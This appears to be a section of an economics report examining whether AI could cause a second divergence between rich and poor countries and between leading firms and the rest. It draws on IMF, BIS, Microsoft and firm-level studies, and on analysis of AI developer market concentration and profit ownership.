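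These figures are estimates based on partial data. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that Microsoft relies mainly on Windows computers and its own products, such as Bing and Copilot. It sees only part of the activity on Apple devices and lacks consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that Microsoft's researchers take the share of its users who use AI and scale it up using estimates of how many people have a computer and how much they use phones instead. In countries where most people go online only by phone, the result depends heavily on the phone estimate. Countries with too little data receive a regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The estimates are therefore weakest for many of the countries that a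 second divergence would harm most.

An IMF study that Coefficient Giving cites also uses activity on Windows devices and finds that poor countries lag in using language models. It too is likely to miss people who use AI only on a phone.

Data on individual products avoid some of these problems but cover only part of the market. In Anthropic's figures for 2025, Israel and Singapore used its Claude models most per person. The United States, with about 4 per cent of the world's people, accounted for 19 per cent of visits to ChatGPT's website in November 2025. Neither source captures much of the AI use in China, where people mostly use Chinese models.

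The gap is far wider when researchers count visits instead of users. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often in May 2025 as those in low-income countries, 8 times as often as those in lower-middle-income countries and 3 times as often as those in upper-middle-income countries. Microsoft counts someone who asks one question a month and someone who works with a chatbot all day as one user each, so its ratio of 1.8 misses most of this difference. Website traffic excludes phone apps, and this omission could exaggerate the gap. Still, the pattern matches the gap in intensity of use that Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies.

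Middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024, more than their share of the world economy, while low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent.

### Paid use in production

A country can have many AI users without much effect on its output. The Coefficient Giving post mentions a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, but partly for advice on trading cryptocurrency.

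The Council reports business use only for the United States, where estimates vary widely with the definition of use. According to the Census Bureau, fewer than 4 per cent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2023, and about 10 per cent did in September 2025. Data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, suggest that 45 per cent of firms paid for an AI subscription. About 40 per cent of American workers said they used generative AI at work. A figure for Kenyan firms based on one of these definitions could not be meaningfully compared with an American figure based on another.

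Estimates of how much countries gain from AI therefore rely on proxies, such as which jobs people do and how good their internet connections are.

### Estimates from the IMF

*The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, uses three inputs to estimate how much AI could add to GDP over ten years in eight groups of countries.

- Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that involve many abilities AI also has. It is about 60 per cent in advanced economies, 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries.
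- Preparedness is an IMF index from 0 to 1 that combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation, and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 and low-income countries average 0.35.
- Access is whether a country can get the chips, data and other technology it needs. It equals 1 if nothing stands in the way.

The rise in a country's TFP is then

TFP gain = American gain × (exposure × preparedness) / (American exposure × American preparedness) × access

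With American exposure at 60 per cent, a low-income country's productivity gain is roughly 0.43 × 0.45, or a fifth, of the American one. Cerutti and colleagues assume an American gain of either 1.5 or 4.3 per cent over the decade. The lower figure is about twice Acemoglu's estimate, and the higher is somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's. They put these gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade, investment and government policy, which gives the following rises in GDP after ten years.

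| Group | Low productivity gain (per cent) | High productivity gain (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| China | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Other emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Low-income countries | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Rest of the world | 0.7 | 2.2 |

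Cerutti and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. In their results, this holds only against the "rest of the world", a group made up mainly of low-income countries that lack their own data. Advanced economies gain 1.6 to 2 times as much as the low-income countries that the model represents separately. Those low-income countries still gain half as much as the United States, despite a much smaller rise in productivity, because trade and investment also affect output.

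In one alternative scenario, export restrictions or shortages halve the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. GDP in those countries then rises by about 1 percentage point less, and the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. In another scenario, emerging and low-income countries match the best-prepared country in their own group, and the gap narrows but remains.

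The ranking of countries deserves more weight than the exact numbers, but it too follows largely from the assumptions. The formula multiplies exposure by preparedness, and rich countries score higher on both, so their estimated gains are always larger. The model cannot be used to test whether a poorly prepared country might gain a great deal from a single application, as Kenya did from M-Pesa, a mobile payment system that let people without bank accounts send money by phone.

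One finding is that the dollar falls in real terms as AI raises productivity in services that countries rarely trade, such as health care and education, and makes them cheaper in advanced economies. A future comparison at market exchange rates could therefore understate how far American living standards had pulled ahead.

### Evidence from the first year of ChatGPT

Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, look for such differences in actual growth. Their study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) covers 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. In simplified form, they estimate

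industry growth = β × (country's preparedness × industry's exposure) + country effect + industry effect

The country effect removes anything that made a whole economy grow faster, and the industry effect removes anything that helped an industry everywhere. The remaining variation shows whether industries exposed to AI did especially well in prepared countries. If so, finance, which is highly exposed, should have outgrown farming, which is not, by more in Denmark (0.78 on the IMF's preparedness index) than in Nepal (0.35).

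Gambacorta and colleagues find that, on average, a typical difference in preparedness (one standard deviation) goes with about 2 percentage points more growth in a highly exposed industry relative to a little-exposed one. The result holds when they control for the number of industrial robots.

They then calculate what would happen if preparedness rose by the same amount everywhere, so that differences between countries come only from their mix of industries. Compared with Cambodia, which gains least, growth would increase by 0.6 points more in the average advanced economy and 0.4 points more in the average emerging economy. These figures do not measure how much AI has added to growth. Luxembourg and Hong Kong gain most because they have large financial sectors, while Norway gains little because it depends on oil and other extraction. The BIS counts Hong Kong and Singapore as emerging economies,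 which narrows the gap between the two averages.

The study does not establish that AI caused the growth it measures. It has no data on AI use, and it assumes that every country's industries are as exposed to AI as the same industries in America. Countries that score well on preparedness also tend to have better schools and institutions, which could help banks and software firms for reasons unrelated to AI. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and fewer than 4 per cent of American firms used AI in production during 2023, so an effect of 2 points on an industry's growth that year would be remarkably large. Gambacorta and colleagues could have checked for other causes by repeating the analysis for a year before ChatGPT, but they don't report doing so.

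### China, the Gulf states and India

A gap caused by AI need not match the existing divide between rich and poor countries. On the IMF's AI preparedness index, Malaysia scores 0.63 and Italy 0.62, while Chile is slightly ahead of Greece. India scores 0.49, which is closer to Greece's score than to Pakistan's 0.37.

China has the strongest position of any middle-income country, with leading models, large public investment and a preparedness score of 0.64. Cerutti and colleagues expect it to gain less than the advanced economies because so many of its workers are in manufacturing, where jobs are less exposed to AI. But their exposure measure covers only workers, and they acknowledge that AI could benefit Chinese robots and equipment by more than it implies. If AI becomes good at physical work, China's factories could become an advantage, provided the country can make or buy enough advanced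 chips.

The Gulf states were not among the first countries to industrialise, but they have money and energy. Saudi Arabia's state investment fund has set up an AI company, Humain, with a $10 billion venture fund. In a single quarter, the country rose from 30th to 25th in Microsoft's ranking of AI use. The UAE is first in that ranking and eighth in private AI investment. Yet Cerutti and colleagues do not list the UAE separately, so it falls into their "rest of the world" group and gets the same scores as low-income countries. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of chips and robots, Gulf funds could gain from their investments even if local firms made little use of AI.

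India is harder to classify. It ranks 12th in private AI investment, ahead of Japan and Italy, and its start-ups can already use subsidised computing. But its average income is far below China's, and it sells the kind of office services that AI is becoming able to provide. The IMF model groups it with Russia, Viet Nam and other economies that together gain 3 per cent, a figure that does not reflect India's particular advantages and risks.

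Western Europe has the opposite mix to China. Several of its countries use AI more widely than the United States, but between 2013 and 2024 private investors put about $50 billion into AI in the EU, compared with more than $470 billion in the United States. Europe could therefore benefit from using AI while most of the profits go elsewhere.

### Why a few per cent of GDP is not a second divergence

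If American GDP rises by 5.4 per cent over ten years and that of low-income countries by 2.7 per cent, the ratio between them rises by 2.6 per cent. An income gap of 25 to 1 would widen to 25.7 to 1. At that pace, the ratio would take about 270 years to double, whereas the gap between Britain and East Asia more than doubled in the 80 years after 1820.

Ordinary catch-up growth could easily outweigh an effect of this size. At the average speed of convergence between 2005 and 2015, a gap of 25 to 1 would narrow to 20.1 to 1 in a decade, or to 20.6 to 1 with the IMF's estimate for AI included. Convergence has weakened since 2015, for reasons that currently matter more to poor countries than AI does.

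The IMF estimates are also for a rise in the level of GDP, not for permanently faster growth. They assume that AI makes workers somewhat more productive but leaves most human work in place. The gap could be much larger if AI comes to replace workers. If growth then reached 18 per cent, a lag of four to five years, as the Global South now has in AI use, would make the leader roughly twice as rich as the follower.

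## Could the split run between firms?

Productivity differs widely between firms in the same industry. *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) found that among firms in 24 OECD countries in 2013, the top 5 per cent in each industry were three to four times as productive as the others. AI could widen such gaps. Firms that use it well could pull ahead of those that don't, and the companies that develop it could pull ahead of all other firms.

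### Leading firms before generative AI

The gap between leading firms and the rest was already growing in the 2000s. The table gives annual growth in labour productivity for firms with more than 20 employees.

| Sector, 2001–13 | Top 5 per cent of firms (per cent a year) | All other firms (per cent a year) | Total rise in the ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8 | 0.6 | 30 per cent |
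| Services | 3.6 | 0.4 | 47 per cent |

The firms in the top 5 per cent change from year to year, but those in the group have become more likely to stay, and those below it have been catching up more slowly. Andrews and colleagues estimate that the speed of catch-up fell by almost 30 per cent between the late 1990s and 2010–14. Higher prices at the leading firms explain less than a third of the divergence, and only in services. The gap grew most where governments had done least to open markets to competition.

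In the United States, sales have also become more concentrated. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, used census data from 1982 to 2012 to ask whether this helps explain the falling labour share. A "superstar" firm is a very productive one that wins a large part of its market. It can usually charge more above its costs than its rivals can, so wages make up less of its income. In their model

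firm's labour share = labour's weight in production / markup

where the markup is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. If labour's weight is 66 per cent, a firm with a markup of 1.1 pays out 60 per cent of its income in wages, and a firm with a markup of 1.32 pays out 50 per cent. Suppose the second firm grows from a fifth of the industry to half. The industry's labour share falls from 58 to 55 per cent, although neither firm has changed how it treats its workers.

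Most of the American decline came from business moving between firms in this way. When the four largest firms in a manufacturing industry gained 10 percentage points of its sales over five years, payroll's share of value added typically fell by about 1.5 points. Autor and colleagues doubt that weak competition policy is the main explanation, because Europe had similar trends under stricter regulators and the industries that became more concentrated also had faster productivity growth.

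That last result seems to conflict with the work on OECD countries, which found slower overall productivity growth in industries where the productivity gaps between firms grew fastest. Both can be true, because an industry's productivity rises when customers move to its best firms, but rises much less when the best firms improve and the others neither copy them nor close. A gap between firms is therefore not evidence that the whole economy is speeding up.

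### Why AI might favour firms that are already ahead

Custom software costs a lot to build and very little to copy. If connecting AI to a company's records and procedures costs $10 million, a firm with 10,000 employees pays $1,000 per employee, while a firm with 100 pays $100,000 per employee. Walmart's systems for tracking stock gave it this kind of advantage over smaller shops. The argument is weaker for an ordinary chatbot subscription, which costs about the same per person at firms of any size.

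Large firms also have more data. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the example of a manufacturer that adapts a model using its own records of production plans, machinery and product quality, which a newcomer lacks. But the paper also cites work by Joshua Gans showing that firms with less data can catch up if extra data soon stops helping.

The effort of learning to use the technology could also divide firms. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) links this effort to earlier choices, arguing that adopting remote work changed whom firms hired and made them more likely to adopt generative AI later. If each technology prepares a firm for the next, a firm that misses one may fall behind on several.

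### Firms that use AI well and firms that don't

The best evidence on firm size comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), the European study that found an average productivity gain of 4 per cent. It used surveys of about 12,000 EU firms and 800 American ones a year from 2019 to 2024. Weighted by output, 45 per cent of large firms used AI or big-data analytics, against 24 per cent of small ones, and the estimated effects differ even more by firm size.

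| Employees | Effect of AI on output per worker |
|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | No significant effect |
| 10 to 49 | No significant effect |
| 50 to 249 | +4.0 per cent |
| 250 or more | +7.9 per cent |

Firms gained more if they also invested in using the technology. Spending an extra 1 per cent of assets on training added about 5.9 percentage points to the gain, and spending it on software and data added 2.4. Aldasoro and colleagues found no job losses, and wages per employee were about 3 per cent higher.

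Firms that adopt AI may already have been more productive, so the study matches each European firm with five similar American firms and uses the American firms' AI adoption in place of its own. This removes some of the bias but probably not all of it, because the matching relies partly on whether firms innovate and monitor their performance systematically, and both habits could raise productivity without AI. The gain is also small compared with the existing productivity gaps. If leading firms became 7.9 per cent more productive and the others gained nothing, a ratio of 3.6 to 1 would rise to 3.9 to 1.

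Data from OpenAI show a similar pattern of adoption. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared 417 listed American companies that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise with more than 11,000 that had not. The buyers were larger and more valuable, and spent more on research. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold across all customers and nearly fourfold among firms that already had it. So early adopters have been extending their lead in use over firms that still have no AI. However, the researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and a company without ChatGPT Enterprise may use a competitor's product.

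Using AI at all no longer distinguishes leading firms from laggards. European Central Bank research found that about 70 per cent of euro-area firms use it to some extent, but only 7 per cent use it significantly. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that firms that use AI heavily expect faster growth in turnover and plan more investment. Their lead could become self-reinforcing, though expectations are weak evidence that it has. Most executives have yet to see any effect on productivity, and Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found that those who used AI themselves used it for only about an hour and a half a week.

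Inside firms, AI has often helped weaker workers most. But *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan 2026) cites evidence that growth from AI investment is concentrated in larger firms. These findings are compatible. Suppose two firms each have one worker who produces 100 units and another who produces 60. One firm adopts AI, and its workers now produce 105 and 75. The gap between its workers shrinks from 40 units to 30, but the firm now produces 20 units more than the other.

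But AI may not always narrow the gap between colleagues. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of students, argues that people who are good at questioning a model and checking its answers gain much more than others.

Big firms may not stay ahead, either. Chatterji and colleagues cite Kim and Koning's finding that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which the best size for a firm depends on how well its members coordinate, not on how competent they are. If the model is right, more competent AI could give large firms a new advantage from their size only if it also coordinated well.

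### AI developers and everyone else

Developing a leading model costs a lot up front, while serving one more customer costs little. The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on training runs had been roughly tripling every year. One model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so its developer can spread the cost over many industries.

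These costs limit how many developers can survive. Suppose customers pay developers $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support five developers. If that cost triples while the $100 billion only doubles, it can support three. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster.

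They also describe several ways in which one developer could come to dominate, as happened with search engines and social networks. Users get used to one product, and their conversations provide some training data. Network effects are weaker than on a social network, since a chatbot gets little better for its user when a friend joins. Using AI to do AI research could matter more, because a lab with the best internal models could build their successors faster than anyone else.

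Predictions of monopoly have not come true so far. When Vipra and Korinek wrote *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and they thought the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that leading labs were barely covering the cost of running their models.

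Competition is still strong in late 2026. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed models, which limits what any firm can charge for last year's abilities. OpenAI's revenue is far larger than it was in 2024, but it still loses a lot of money.

AI developers may be losing money because competition is passing the benefits of AI to customers, in which case developers will never earn exceptional profits. Or they may be accepting losses in a contest that a few firms will eventually win. Many digital platforms lost money for years until only one or two survived, and the survivors then raised their margins. Growiec and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest that the industry is keeping prices low to grow quickly. Developers' current financial accounts cannot settle which explanation is right. A better test will be whether prices stay low after some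 of the leading labs drop out.

For now, market power is easier to find among suppliers. By one estimate, Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, points out that a high share alone doesn't prove that a company can overcharge, since an efficient firm may have won its customers fairly. But a developer with no other source of chips is in a weak position to keep its profits.

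### Could one company have its own growth regime?

A company can grow much faster than the economy while it is small. Suppose a developer produces 0.1 per cent of world output and doubles its production every year, while the rest of the world's output grows by 3 per cent a year. After seven years, the developer produces almost a tenth of the total and adds about 9 percentage points to annual world growth. After a little over ten years, it produces as much as the rest of the world combined. Korinek and Vipra note that no sector can outgrow the whole economy forever, so by then either the developer's growth has slowed or the world economy has moved to a much faster rate of growth.

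To get that far, a developer might keep its best models for itself. Its lead would then have to grow faster than others could copy it. If it starts six months ahead and its internal models let it progress twice as fast as its rivals, after a year it is 18 months ahead, measured at the rivals' pace. But if the rivals achieve the same speed-up six months after the leader, the lead returns to six months and stays there, although each month now brings twice as much progress. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled makes such a speed-up plausible, but it covers only one company, so it doesn't show that others lack a similar advantage.

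The developer would also have to make money without selling its best product. A lab that withholds a model loses revenue that would have paid for its next chips, and a rival with a slightly worse model can take its customers. It could instead use the model to run its own drug company or engineering firm, but it would need laboratories, factories, licences and buyers. Past superstar firms narrowed their range of businesses rather than expanding it. The largest firm in a typical American industry was active in 13 other industries in 1982 and in fewer than nine by 2012.

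The work that AI cannot do also limits how far one firm could pull ahead. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, perfect AI for all cognitive work raises GDP by 19 per cent. A single developer that somehow kept the whole gain would receive about 16 per cent of the larger GDP. It could then keep outgrowing the economy only if it also automated physical work or took income from others.

A partial version is more likely, in which a developer gives favoured customers early access to its models. OpenAI let companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before its general release. A few weeks' advantage meant little then, but it could matter much more if models improved very quickly. Early access would also connect the two splits, since the best-placed users would be those closest to a developer.

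Governments could intervene well before one company reached a tenth of world output. In July 2024, competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union issued a joint warning about AI markets. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring leading labs to share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their most capable tools. They also discuss the rules for electricity companies, which must serve similar customers on similar terms. But prompt access conflicts with safety if a lab is holding back a model because it is dangerous. A government might also prefer to protect a national champion, especially one whose technology has military uses.

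Competition from labs a few months behind the leader currently seems the strongest of these limits. It would weaken if the cost of staying at the frontier drove most of those labs out, so the number of developers near the frontier deserves more attention than any one developer's profits.

### Who would own and tax the profits

A gap between firms becomes a gap between countries when the profits go abroad. Growiec and colleagues include this in their model by letting foreigners own a share ζ of the AI used in a country. If τ is the tax rate on income from AI, residents keep

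(1 − τ) × (1 − ζ) × income from AI

Suppose AI in a country earns $100 billion, foreigners own 90 per cent of it and the tax rate is 20 per cent. Residents keep $8 billion after tax. If the government can tax everything earned in the country, it collects $20 billion, so $28 billion stays in the country. If it can tax only residents, it collects $2 billion, so $10 billion stays.

Which country can tax an AI company's profits depends largely on where the company has a taxable presence and where it records those profits. A firm in Nairobi can buy access to a model that runs in Virginia and belongs to a company in California. Kenya records the purchase as an import and may have little right to tax the profit from it. If the company built a data centre in Kenya instead, the profit would count towards Kenyan GDP and would be easier to tax, but the after-tax profit would still belong to the company's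 shareholders. Kenya's GDP could then catch up with that of richer countries while Kenyans' incomes lagged behind.

Pension funds and governments can own part of a successful developer based in another country. In practice, though, few people own many shares, and Growiec and colleagues note that stakes in technology start-ups are even more concentrated than those in listed companies.

OpenAI's early structure was an unusual attempt to spread the gains. Its non-profit parent was to receive all profits once investors had earned an agreed multiple of their money, reportedly 100 times for Microsoft's first $1 billion. This cap on investors' returns would have mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which is when ownership matters most. In October 2024, the company committed to a new structure in which the non-profit would hold only a minority stake.
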